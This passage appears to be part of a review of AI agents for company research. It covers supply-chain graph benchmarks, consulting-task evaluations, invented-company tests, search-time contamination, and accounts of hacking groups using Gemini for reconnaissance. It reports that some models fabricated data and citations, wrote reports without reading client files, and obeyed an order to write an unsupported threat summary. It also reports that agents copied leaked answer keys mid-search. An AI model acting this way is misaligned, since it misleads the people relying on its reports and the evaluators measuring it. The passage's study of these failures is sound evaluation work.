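Helicase ranked first in every group, largely because its answers were more complete. On multi-hop questions about well-documented products, it found 86% of the correct items, while the other systems found between 28% and 48%. Completeness matters for supply chains because a supplier missing from the list may be the one that causes problems.

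Long and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that frontier models and existing agent frameworks fail on SCQA. Claude Opus 4.6, working from memory alone, scored 0.63 on the hardest group, well ahead of the two search agents built on a weaker model (0.32 and 0.39). The study tested search only with Qwen models, not with Claude, the strongest model in the comparison. Search raised the graph score of Qwen3-235B by 0.07 with ReAct and by 0.14 with Tree-of-Thoughts. The same gains would have brought Claude to between 0.70 and 0.77, still below Helicase, but a stronger model may well gain more from search. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.6. The study does establish that a well-organized team of agents on a modest model can beat a much stronger model that has no web access.

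Claude's results also suggest that some of the low-visibility facts are not obscure. Without opening a page, it answered 11 of the 20 low-visibility questions about single facts, so many of these facts must have been in its training data. The examples concern McDonald's, Tesla and Procter & Gamble. People write a great deal about such firms and their suppliers, so a fact missing from the company's own website can still be fairly well known. The scores may not carry over to small companies that few people write about.

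Each group has twenty questions, so a single answer moves the accuracy by five points. A system that is right 86% of the time would answer all twenty correctly about once in twenty attempts, so Helicase's perfect score on the hard single facts does not show that it never errs on such questions. The judge accepted all twenty answers but found suitable sources for only thirteen (65%), which leaves seven correct answers without a source that a reader could sensibly use to verify them. Helicase is unlikely to have answered all seven from memory, since the larger Qwen model recalled only one of the twenty answers. More probably, it relied on websites that the judge considered unsuitable. The judge saw only which websites Helicase cited, so even the thirteen may include pages that do not support the answer.

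To find out which parts of the system mattered, Long and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the hardest questions. When a single agent did all the work, the graph score fell from 0.85 to 0.45. They write in one place that this version did worse than both simple search agents, but in their reported results it scored higher than both. The score fell to 0.68 with one query per task instead of up to ten, to 0.73 when the planner ignored uncertainty, and to 0.65 when the planner used uncertainty calculated by a simpler rule. Poor estimates of uncertainty may therefore guide a search less well than no estimates, although with twenty questions the difference could be chance. The large effect of using a single agent agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings on personal profiles, where the software around GPT-4o multiplied the number of facts it collected.

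Helicase cost an estimated $0.20 to $0.45 per question, based on token use and list prices, so running it on the whole benchmark would cost $16 to $36. ReAct cost $0.15 per question, Tree-of-Thoughts $0.20 and Claude $0.45. Long and colleagues contrast the few minutes that Helicase needs with the weeks that analysts traditionally spend mapping suppliers, but the study has no human baseline. Timing the annotators, who did the same work by hand to compile the answer key, would have supplied one. If the key is published as planned, later agents might find the answers on the web instead of researching them.

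### Tesla's lithium

One of the low-visibility, multi-hop questions was which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines. The evidence is spread across mining contracts, company filings, battery suppliers' announcements and industry analyses. Helicase built a graph with 28 nodes and 45 edges in five rounds. Twenty-five of the nodes represent two raw materials, five Australian mining companies, five refiners, three battery cell makers, four Tesla factories, Tesla itself and five products. Helicase flagged the other three as uncertain because it could not confirm the operating status of the facilities or relationships they represented.

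Starting from the mine, the graph links Pilbara Minerals, a mining company, to several Chinese refiners, including Ganfeng Lithium. Ganfeng reportedly supplies Tesla directly. On the other routes, the lithium goes from a refiner to a cell maker (Panasonic, CATL or LG Energy Solution), then to a Tesla factory in Nevada, Shanghai, Berlin or Texas, and ends up in a car such as the Model 3 or a storage battery such as the Powerwall. Claude named some of the mining companies but left out the refiners, and ReAct found information on mining but didn't trace the material further.

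The average uncertainty fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Nearly all of the fall must have come in the first two rounds, because the stopping rule means that uncertainty changed only slightly in each of the last three. Uncertainty ended below 0.10 for links between factories and products, but stayed above 0.30 for links between mines and refiners. This makes sense because Tesla advertises what its factories make, while a refiner has little reason to publicize where it buys its ore.

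However, the graph gives an uncertainty for each link but not for a whole route. Suppose the link from mine to refiner has a confidence of 0.7 and the next three links have 0.9 each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole route is right is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 51%. Even if every link is real, the metal may not have travelled the whole route. A refiner that buys ore from Australia and elsewhere may send the Australian lithium to another customer. The graph shows how Australian lithium could reach a Powerwall, but delivery records would be needed to show that it does. The graph also stops at whole products, although the question asked about components.

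The second worked example, the Procter & Gamble question, produced a graph of 17 nodes and 29 edges. Long and colleagues imagine a purchasing manager at the company using the graph to discover that panthenol for three of its brands comes mainly from two suppliers. This is an odd choice of user, since a purchasing manager could look up direct suppliers in the company's own records. The method would be more useful to the manager for identifying the suppliers' suppliers, and most useful to outsiders, who have no such records.

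### When agreement is not confirmation

The uncertainty of a new fact in the graph is that of the most conclusive search that found it. In each later round, Helicase multiplies the fact's uncertainty by that of every new search in support of it:

new uncertainty = old uncertainty × uncertainty of search 1 × uncertainty of search 2 × …

If a fact has an uncertainty of 0.5 and two searches confirm it, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, Helicase would multiply the three to get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 and report 92% confidence. This makes sense if each number is the chance that one piece of evidence is worthless and those chances are independent, because 0.08 is then the chance that all three are worthless. But if both searches rest on the same article, they are right or wrong together and should count as one confirmation. The uncertainty should then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 80% confidence.

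The error grows with every copy. Five searches that each end at a reprint of the same mistaken article would lower the uncertainty from 0.5 to about 0.005. Copies can also distort a search's own uncertainty score, before the scores are multiplied. If the parallel queries within a search return reprints of the same press release, the results agree perfectly and the search gets a low uncertainty score.

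The rule also can never raise a fact's uncertainty, because every factor lies between 0 and 1. A search with badly conflicting results might score 0.9. If the system still counts it as evidence for the fact, the uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Ten such searches would lower it to 0.17, whereas an investigator who kept finding conflicting reports would normally become less sure.

The product may understate the chance of error even when the sources are independent. The score of 0.4 could instead mean that one search, starting from even odds, leaves a 40% chance that the fact is false. The correct calculation would then multiply the odds of false against true, which are 4 to 6 after one search and 16 to 36 after two. That is a 31% chance of error rather than 8%. The right reading is unclear because the score is a language model's impression of how well some search results agree, and nobody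 has measured how often a search with a score of 0.4 is wrong.

Long and colleagues acknowledge the independence problem. They write that Helicase will give high confidence to a false claim recycled across analyst reports, trade press and aggregator sites, and that detecting such copying remains an open problem. The problem is older than language models. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes earlier research on networks that exchange estimates, where an estimate can return to its origin as part of another one and be counted twice, making the result look more certain than it is. *LaunderBench* (2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for apparent corroboration that traces back to one weak source, and tests whether models discount it when the dependence is visible.

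A partial remedy is to count origins instead of pages. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) requires a model that judges search agents to trace each cited source to the origin of its support and group the sources by this "evidence root", so two articles based on one press release count as one root and two separate interviews count as two. If Helicase multiplied once per root, the fact in the example would correctly end at 0.2. But the system would have to find the roots first, and a trade article that repeats a rumour may not give the rumour's source.

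The agents themselves can be a shared source of error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount a message repeated word for word, but warns that three agents with the same underlying model or the same documents may give much less independent information than three messages suggest. In Helicase, the same model searches, reasons and scores the agreement, so an error this model tends to make could pass every stage.

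Long and colleagues call the resulting confidence figures calibrated, meaning that stated confidence should match how often the facts are right. They measure this by the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of facts that were correct. The gap for Helicase was 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the simpler rule, which keeps only the lowest uncertainty seen so far. A gap of 25 percentage points is still large. A system that was 95% confident on average and right 70% of the time would have it, and so would one that was 60% confident and right 85% of the time. Because the measure compares only averages, too much confidence in some facts can cancel out too little in others. A system that gave every fact 85% confidence would have a gap of zero if 85% of them were right, but its figures would not help anyone decide which facts to check. The multiplication improves on the simpler rule,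 but its figures are more useful for ranking facts for review than as probabilities.

### Search snippets and company filings

Helicase investigates one question at a time. Two other studies from 2026 map many firms at once, and they made opposite choices about sources.

Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, aimed for breadth, starting with 130,685 Chinese companies, 4,509 of them listed on a stock exchange and the rest large unlisted firms. They ran five searches for each company, such as its name with "major suppliers", and kept the top ten results. A language model read only the snippets, the short passages that a search engine shows with each result, and extracted the partner's name, the kind of relationship and the product. The resulting network has 522,920 firms and 722,115 links.

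Fukada and Mizuno compared their results with CSMAR, a database compiled from the annual reports of listed Chinese firms, which typically name no more than five suppliers and five customers. For the listed firms alone, the snippets gave 61,086 links against 6,534 in CSMAR, or 9.3 times as many. State Grid has the most links in CSMAR, with 29, while Huawei, which is not listed, has the most in the full snippet network, with 1,610. Fukada and Mizuno plausibly argue that analyses based on disclosures alone underrate such firms. But Huawei's suppliers have good reason to publicize the relationship, so the count reflects publicity as well as trade.

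Fukada and Mizuno measured the size of the network and the cost of building it, but nobody checked a sample of the links to see how many were real. They labelled each link by the type of website it came from. More than half of the links for listed firms came only from the lowest category, which includes aggregators, forums and unknown sites. Excluding the two lowest categories leaves 27,790 links, still over four times as many as in CSMAR. Only 327 came from sites labelled as a company's own. Even a link from a good site can be wrong, because a model can misread the snippet. Fukada and Mizuno also acknowledge that one firm may appear under several names, which inflates the count.

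The Helicase study compared the snippets with the full pages behind them in a trial with 100 firms. The full pages yielded 69,024 distinct relationships and the snippets 3,488, about a twentieth as many. But the model had to process 251 times as much text for the full pages. Snippets are therefore an efficient way to decide which firms deserve a closer look, but a poor way to list one firm's suppliers.

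*LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) used better documents and covered far fewer firms. Agents running on Claude read the latest annual reports of 42 large Nasdaq-listed companies. They produced 547 records of relationships and had to attach a verbatim quotation to each. The report named the partner in 234 records, and the agent inferred it in another 148. For example, the chipmaker Micron reported that one unnamed customer brought in about 17% of its revenue. The agent identified the customer as Nvidia, and a later disclosure confirmed this. The customer's identity was low-visibility information, and the case shows that leaving a name out of a filing no longer hides it very well.

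Two more agents received no documents and listed relationships from memory. Yang and Zhang then pooled all the votes, weighting each by the reliability of its source and starting from a 2% chance that any two firms are connected. An agent working from memory that is 90% sure raises the estimate to only 30%, while a filing that names the partner raises it to 90% at the same confidence. Repeated records from the same kind of source count for a quarter as much. This method is more cautious than Helicase's multiplication, although all the agents run on one model and may share its mistakes.

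The final network has 149 links, which include competition, licensing and partnerships as well as supply relationships. An AI auditor with web access tried to refute 30 of them and confirmed 23, found four plausible, and refuted three. The abstract reports a precision of 88%, but that covers only the 25 sampled links with a weight of at least 0.1. Across all 30, the figure is 77%. All three refuted links had very low weights, so a low weight is a useful warning. However, the auditor is itself a language model, and the audit did not measure recall. Memory alone would have produced 135 links and the filings alone 109, which again reflects how famous these companies are.

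### The links that stay invisible

*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, comes closer to measuring what such methods miss. It used GPT-4o-mini to extract business relationships from archived company websites. Measured against human readers' judgments, the model recognized pages that describe such a relationship with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70. This recall does not account for relationships missing from the pages, so the team also compared its supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For the firms that both covered, the websites gave 1,692 links and the database 3,031, but only 380 appeared in both.

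Such a small overlap suggests that both sources miss many links. If the database contains 22% of the links found on websites and about the same share of all links, these firms have about 13,500 links between them, and the two sources together list about a third of those. This estimate is rough. It would be too high if either source contains false links, and too low if both tend to include the same well-publicized relationships, which seems likely. Köse and colleagues compare their network with tax records and similarly conclude that most links are not publicly declared.

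Some kinds of relationship are more likely to be missing than others. Fukada and Mizuno expect confidential, strategically sensitive and very ordinary relationships to stay hidden, and stress that a missing link does not mean that no relationship exists. Long and colleagues add informal relationships and secret product formulas to this list. An ordinary purchase of cardboard boxes may go unreported because nobody thought it worth mentioning, even though a shortage of boxes can stop a factory. In the American filings, 28.3% of the records named only a category, such as "uranium suppliers", which the agents could not match to a company.

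A visible link also leaves out much of what someone would need to act on it. Köse and colleagues could not determine how much the firms traded or exactly how long a relationship lasted. The weights in the American study are a model's estimates of importance. None of the systems checked whether a buyer had a second supplier or enough stock to wait for one, and none contacted a supplier to ask. According to tax data that Köse and colleagues cite, around 55% of supply links turn over from one year to the next, so a graph built from several years of trade news will probably contain many that have ended.

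Pichler and colleagues want governments to combine their tax records into a far more complete map of supply chains, under strict controls because supply data can be used as a weapon. Fukada and Mizuno similarly warn that their web method could enable economic coercion if anyone develops it into deeper corporate intelligence. Controls on tax records would protect the complete map, but they would not stop an agent from assembling a partial one from public pages for less than fifty cents a question.

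## Company profiles: consulting tasks and tests on invented organizations

People usually order a company profile to help them make a decision, such as whether to enter a market or replace a supplier. An agent preparing one must combine facts correctly and draw a conclusion the client can use. In a demanding test of this from May 2026, experts accepted about one report in seven.

### Seventy consulting tasks

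*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Management consulting experts wrote the 70 tasks, each of which came with two to four client files, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF report. Some tasks confined the agent to these files, and others also required a web search. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well agents reason about a company when they already have much of the evidence.

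A former consultant from a leading firm graded each report in two ways, and a second expert reviewed the grades. The grader first went through a list of yes-or-no checks, about 15 per task, and then rated the report from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision and format. The combined score gives both parts equal weight:

score = ½ × percentage of checks passed + ½ × (mean rating ÷ 3) × 100

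A zero on any criterion sets the whole score to zero. To be acceptable, a report must pass at least 80% of the checks and have a mean rating of at least 2.5, with no zeros. A report that passes 12 of 15 checks and has ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 scores 80 but is not acceptable, because its mean rating is 2.4.

| | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Mean rating (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
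| Combined score | 61.4 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Acceptable reports, of 70 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| Reports with a zero for data integrity | 7 | 22 | 16 |
| Reports with fabricated data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Reports with calculation errors that spread | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Reports written without reading the files | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Reports that missed a trap | 10 | 24 | 13 |

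The difference in the number of acceptable reports is too small to rank the agents, but o3's lead over Claude in the combined score is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the three agents produced an acceptable report for 25 of the 70 tasks (36%). A client who ran all three would still have had to work out which reports were acceptable.

Scores varied widely by kind of task, which the averages do not show. Claude did best where the agent had to work out quantities that the task did not mention (65.0) and worst where the report had to follow a strict format (12.8). Gemini showed the reverse pattern, scoring 19.5 on the first kind of task and 68.0 on the second. Most likely, o3 produced nothing usable seven times and otherwise avoided the worst mistakes. Asthana and colleagues describe it as an agent that fails evenly, because it received exactly seven zeros on each of the five criteria.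 But only seven of its reports contained any zero, so those seven must have scored zero on every criterion. Technical failures also affected seven of o3's reports.

The study has no human baseline. Consultants wrote the tasks and graded the reports, but none did the tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many human reports would have passed.

### Traps, and mistakes in the answer key

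The experts built traps into the tasks by imitating the faults of real company files, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicts the text. In one task, a clothing company must choose how to ship containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. A fixed contract costs $9.9 million, while the market rate costs $4.95 million plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. The company's policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, which brings the market-rate total to $8.19 million and makes it look cheaper. But the policy requires the current price of $620 a ton, which brings the total to $9.97 million and makes the fixed contract the better choice. Several agents used the placeholder and confidently recommended the wrong option.

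However, the two options cost the same at about $611 a ton, which falls within the answer key's expected price range of $600 to $650. At $600, the market rate is $90,000 cheaper. An agent that did everything right on a day with that price could still fail the check on the final decision.

The solution to another example contains an error. It multiplies a unit cost of 103 rupees by 1.5 million units and gets 154.5 crore rupees, but a crore is ten million, so the correct result is 15.45 crore. If the graders used this solution as the key, they marked correct answers wrong.

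A third example comes closest to ordinary company research. An Indian maker of car parts wants to know whether it can win 10% of the European market within five years, and according to a note in a spreadsheet, it can only export. The expert answers no, because the firm would need 4,350 crore rupees in sales and could reach at most about 3,050. The expert assumes the firm can win no more than 5% of sales to car manufacturers, and a consultant who thought 9% possible would have answered yes.

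The paper explains only five tasks in detail, and these are three of them, so the other 65 probably contain similar problems. The agents may therefore have done somewhat better than their scores indicate. But the average report failed six to eight of its 15 checks, too many to be explained by errors in the answer key.

### One wrong revenue figure

Asthana and colleagues illustrate how much a single error could cost with the example of a packaging company that wants to spend less on incoming freight. If an agent miscalculates one segment's fifth-year revenue, the resulting plan would commit the company to about €4.5 billion of capital spending based on the wrong figure. The paper does not show the calculation, but invented figures can illustrate how such an error happens.

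Suppose the segment earns €10 billion in Year 1 and grows by 6% a year, and the company will invest only if revenue passes €13 billion by Year 5. Revenue grows four times by Year 5, reaching €12.6 billion, so the company should not invest. An agent that applies the growth rate five times gets €13.4 billion, which is only 6% too high but enough to make it recommend investing the entire €4.5 billion.

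This kind of error is hard to notice because everything calculated from the wrong figure is consistent with it. To find the error, someone has to go back to the file and recalculate the revenue. Errors that spread in this way affected 96 of the 210 reports. The €4.5 billion is hypothetical, and a real board would be unlikely to approve that much based on one unchecked report, but smaller decisions get less scrutiny.

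### Fabricated and misattributed facts

Claude's most frequent fault was fabricated data, which appeared in 48 of its 70 reports. This count is rough, because a language model sorted the graders' written comments into types of failure, and a second, rule-based sorting agreed with it only loosely. But the experts also gave Claude a zero for data integrity 22 times, which supports the finding.

One cause seems to be that Claude often wrote its report without reading the client's files. An agent that cannot open a file should say so, but Claude tended to write plausible content instead. Asthana and colleagues ran Claude as a general model with a search tool, while the other two were dedicated research products, so a better setup might have prevented some of this.

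A false citation can be harder to spot than a false number. In a task about delivery riders in India, Claude was supposed to use only the client's files, but it cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two programming questions from Stack Overflow. All three pages exist, so a program that only checks whether links work would not flag them. The graders had to open each source and compare it with the claim.

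*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 1,000 reports by older agents. Fabricated content, such as professional-sounding methods or references with no basis, was the most common of 14 types of failure, at 19% of all failures. Collecting too little outside information came second at 16%, and the two tended to occur together. These percentages do not show how many reports contained a fabrication.

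### DRBench: invented companies and real web pages

False statements about a real company are hard to count because people may disagree about what is true. A company's price-earnings ratio, for instance, depends on whether the source uses past or forecast earnings. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's test of finance agents, includes 25 requests for profiles of companies such as Apple. It evaluates these profiles by whether their statements are based on sources, and scores accuracy only on questions about invented accounting records.

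Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented whole companies for *DRBench*. Language models wrote a profile of each company and of an employee with a question. The researchers then chose a real web page with relevant facts, and the models wrote internal facts to go with it, along with irrelevant ones to distract the agent. The researchers hid each internal fact in an email, chat, spreadsheet or other file full of unrelated material, and people reviewed the results. The benchmark has 100 tasks with 1,093 sub-questions, each matching one fact the agent should report.

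One task is about Lee's Market, an invented grocer that wants to use an American food-tracing rule, FSMA 204, to win customers' trust. Its files show that loyalty accounts covered 85% of transactions as of the second quarter of 2024. GPT-5 reported both the share and the date. Llama 3.1 left out the date and got no credit. That grading is strict but sensible, because a company figure without a date is of little use a year later.

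OpenAI's Deep Research, running on GPT-5, found 42.0% of the expected facts when it received the files directly. Gemini found 40.9% and Perplexity 34.2%. The benchmark's own agent, also running on GPT-5, found 38.9% when given the files and 36.5% when it had to retrieve them from the company's chat, email and storage systems. An older model that could only click through a browser found 1.1%.

The agents scored low mostly because they missed relevant facts. They included almost none of the distracting ones. The cited source supported about 84% of the claims in OpenAI's reports, so at that rate a profile with a hundred claims would still contain about 16 without an adequate source. Extra findings earned no credit even if they were true and useful, so the scores may understate how informative the reports were.

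Reports could be well written and still omit most of the expected facts. With GPT-4o, the benchmark's own agent found only 13% of those facts, yet a language model rated the quality of its reports at 88 out of 100. With GPT-5, the agent found almost three times as many facts and its reports scored 93. A client who judged the reports by how complete they seemed would barely have noticed the difference.

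All of the agents also failed to retrieve the required facts from the public web, the part of the task that most resembles open-source research. In the Lee's Market task, they searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices", although the question included the name of the rule they needed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well search more precisely. The rest of DRBench tests the kind of research an employee would do, because an outsider would have no access to the company's emails.

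### The CtrlZ Society

Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) tested how models interpret public information about an organization. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, a paper for a 2026 conference on cyber warfare, they invented a group called the CtrlZ Society. They wrote its social media posts, a Reddit thread, a blog post, a Telegram message, a domain registration, a news article and other material, and gave all of it to eight models. The study tests only analysis, because the models did not have to find the material themselves.

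| Model | Matching accounts to the group | Timeline | Tracing claims to sources | Awareness of possible errors | Whole investigation | Wrote a false threat summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | High | High | High | High | High | No |
| GPT | High | High | High | Medium | High | No |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | No |
| Meta | High | Medium | High | High | High | Yes |
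| Gemini | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Grok | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Mistral Large | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |

All eight models produced a timeline, and all correctly said that the material did not link the group to foreign intelligence services. Their most common unsupported claim was about the group's location. Many suggested Iceland, because the group had registered its web domain through a company that the study describes as Icelandic. But a registrar's location reveals little about where its customers are. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, every model conceded that the inference might be wrong. Claude 3, which had the best ratings, went further than the others and added more claims that could be inaccurate.

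The researchers also tried to push the models towards a false conclusion. When told that several analysts considered the group extremist, the models disagreed, although Mistral did so only partially, according to the ratings. A direct order to write a short intelligence summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat, which the material did not support, worked better. Five of the eight models complied, according to the ratings. The paper's text names only four, omitting Grok, and says that most models refused.

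Meta's model was rated highly for tracing its claims and for the investigation as a whole, but it still described the group as a danger to "state and corporate digital infrastructure." In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a planted document misled the agents, but here the request alone misled the model. A manager who asks for a profile showing that a supplier is unreliable might get one regardless of the evidence.

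The study's ratings are too coarse to give an error rate, and it does not count false statements. It identifies one model only as "GPT", and two others, Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024. The study is useful for the kinds of mistakes it records, which a tester could now look for in newer agents.

### When the answers are on the web

A model cannot learn about an invented organization in training until the testers publish their material. Once they do, an agent with a search tool may also find the answer key during the test, which researchers call search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) measured this with six sets of medical exam questions. The main agent was Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches the researchers could follow step by step.

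In a typical case, the agent searches for a symptom, opens a study website that contains the exam question with its answer, and drops its own reasoning. On one Indian exam set, the agent had the right answer in 19% of cases just before it found the question and answer online, and in 79% one step later.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from a set of 149 very hard questions. The agent got 24.8% of them right overall, but only 20.8% of those where its searches returned no web addresses linked to benchmarks. It saw the actual answer to only three questions. Without those three, its score would have been 23.3%, so the leaked answers added about 1.5 percentage points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the questions with and without benchmark-linked results.

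Even frequent leaks can have little effect on a score. On the Indian set, the agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions, but excluding those questions would lower its score only from 87% to about 85%. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions, but it scored 97% without search, compared with 99% with it.

The effect could be much larger in tests about obscure companies, because the model would know few of the answers. If an agent can answer 40% of the questions without the answer key and finds the key to a quarter of the rest, its score rises to 55%. Nobody has measured this effect for organizations, but the risk is real because DRBench's data are public and Asthana and colleagues plan to release their tasks.

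One remedy is to invent new companies faster than their answers can spread. *Era by Eon* (2026) describes a program that generates a company with 250 customers and 2,500 deals, writes its documents, and computes the correct answers. Changing one starting number produces a different company with different contracts and calls. Before each test, the program recomputes every answer from the records the agent will see and drops any question that fails the check. The consulting benchmark's rupee totals would have benefited from a similar check.

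### Real companies or invented ones

Invented companies tend to be tidier than real ones. DRBench's reviewers checked that the generated files did not contradict each other, but contradictions are among the main difficulties in researching a real company. A companion paper, *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), describes more realistic records, with duplicate customers and files that still belong to employees who have left. But a designer has to think of each complication, and would probably include someone like Tarn & Loveday's retired founder, who still approves every jar, only if they knew of a similar case.

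The larger gap is in search, because an invented company has no trade press, no former employees who post about it, and no other firm of the same name to confuse it with. The CSIR models received their evidence in one package, and DRBench's agents had to search for most of theirs, but only in a handful of company systems. A high score on such tests shows that an agent can read documents about an organization, but not that it could have found them. Tests on real companies do test search, but their answer keys are less certain and the model can draw on its memory.

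*DeepFinance* (2026) uses real business records with identifying details removed. Each task comes with about 19 files, including emails, financial models and contracts, some of which conflict. Using real records preserves the disorder of real companies, and anonymizing them makes it harder for a model to rely on memory. Removing names may not be enough, however, since Yang and Zhang's agents could identify an unnamed customer as Nvidia from the circumstances.

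Testers could also add pages about invented companies to a frozen copy of the web. An agent would then have to find these pages among millions of others, and the testers would still know every answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to DRBench, already runs some agents on a fixed copy of the English Wikipedia, so the technical side is manageable.

### Results from newer models

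The best test of newer models on company research is *LifeSearch* (2026), by Wang, Jin and colleagues at Tencent. In August 2026 they ran 12 agents on 203 tasks with about 20 requirements each, and they scored research on companies and competitors separately. In this category, GPT-5.6 Sol met 62.9% of the requirements, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 5 met 52.4%, about 12 points more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which met 40.0%.

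Persistence may explain part of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 12 steps per task, Claude Opus 5 took 39 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 86. Of the 12 agents, those that took more steps generally scored higher. This fits the earlier finding that agents often stop searching too soon, although the stronger models also differ in other ways.

The remaining failures matter for company profiles. Some agents used current figures when the task asked about an earlier date, and others wrote fluent summaries that lacked a required number or source. Even GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. The grader, another language model, agreed with human experts on only 84% of individual requirements, but its overall ranking of the agents was close to theirs.

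*DRBench Pro* tests o3-deep-research, an older agent from the consulting study, alongside newer models. It measures how much of a topic a report covers, using Wikipedia as the standard. Claude Opus 5, the best of the newer models, scored 57.0%, moderately ahead of o3-deep-research at 49.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best on company research in *LifeSearch*, scored 47.8%. The topics are not companies, and the newer models used ordinary web search without a dedicated research product.

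There are also signs of progress on calculation errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, found Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly the most accurate model in its two main settings and the most likely to compare its results with outside benchmarks. Such a comparison might catch an implausible revenue figure before it spreads to the rest of the work. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which sets whole professional projects, Claude scored 65.0 out of 100 and GPT 63.7, but Claude took more than ten hours per project and GPT about two. One of Claude's projects had perfectly consistent documents but scored only 60 for acceptance because it left the conditions for authorization too vague.

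The best agents at the end of 2026 would therefore probably have higher acceptance rates than the 13% to 16% from May. Omissions remain common, since even the strongest agent in *LifeSearch* missed over a third of what a company researcher should deliver. It is harder to tell whether agents now fabricate less, because neither *LifeSearch* nor *DRBench Pro* counts invented facts separately from missing ones.

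## Organizational structure: how hacking groups have used language models to study targets

Hacking groups study an organization before they break into it, a stage security professionals call reconnaissance. They act on what they find, which nobody had to do in most of the tests described so far. AI companies and security firms have published accounts of groups that used language models for reconnaissance. The accounts give no accuracy scores, but they show what determined users want to know about an organization and, in a few cases, what they did next.

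### Questions to a chatbot

Google's threat analysts track hacking groups and can see what some of these groups ask Gemini, Google's model. The February edition of their quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers the last months of 2025. In most of its cases, a person asked Gemini questions, read the answers and decided what to ask next, so Gemini worked as a research assistant rather than an agent that chose its own steps.

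One North Korean group often poses as a corporate recruiter to reach people in the defense industry. It used Gemini to look up major defense and cybersecurity companies and to map particular technical jobs and their salaries. A fake recruiter needs this information to make an offer that convinces someone who knows what such a job pays. Google says this kind of activity blurs the line between routine professional research and reconnaissance. It also says the research supported the group's planning, but doesn't name any attack that resulted.

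A Chinese group came closer to studying organizations themselves. It used Gemini and other AI systems to research individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and the structure and operations of separatist organizations in several countries. Such organizations file no accounts and advertise no jobs, so describing their structure correctly would be much harder than listing the professors at a famous university. Google did not publish Gemini's answers and saw no attack that resulted directly from the research, but soon afterwards the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan. The timing is weak evidence that the research helped, because a group already planning a campaign there would look up people there anyway.

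An Iranian group used Gemini to search for the official email addresses of particular organizations and to research their possible business partners, so that it would have a believable reason for making contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. This requires some knowledge of whom the institution's staff would expect to hear from. Google doesn't report whether anyone answered.

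The clearest link between research and action involves a group whose origin Google has not established. The group used Gemini to look for certain email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The match shows that the group used its list, but not that any of the emails succeeded. Gemini may not have supplied the addresses, since Google describes only what the group was seeking. Email addresses are also among the easiest facts to find. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested in 2024 already found them for most of the professors they named.

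### Departments and outside partners

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more ambitious questions. Users asked models for detailed hierarchies of departments in large enterprises, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for the enterprises' relationships with outside firms. According to Google, this information lets an attacker write to people with administrative rights or access to sensitive data, instead of sending everyone the same message.

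Of the requests Google describes, these come closest to operational institutional knowledge, because they concern who reports to whom and which outsiders a company relies on. But Google doesn't say how many users made them, name any targets or report any outcomes. It is also unclear how good the hierarchies were. A language model can produce a plausible hierarchy for almost any company, whether or not public sources contain one. For Tarn & Loveday, the invented jam maker, it might correctly place the packaging buyer under the head of operations, as the job advertisement indicates, and then make up a typical finance department, and it would leave out the retired founder who approves every jar.

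A phishing campaign can tolerate such mistakes. If one of the people in the hierarchy doesn't exist, the message bounces and the sender tries the next name. The same error would be much more serious for someone trying to predict how the company would respond to a shortage. Hacking groups keep asking for hierarchies, which suggests that the answers meet the low standard phishing requires.

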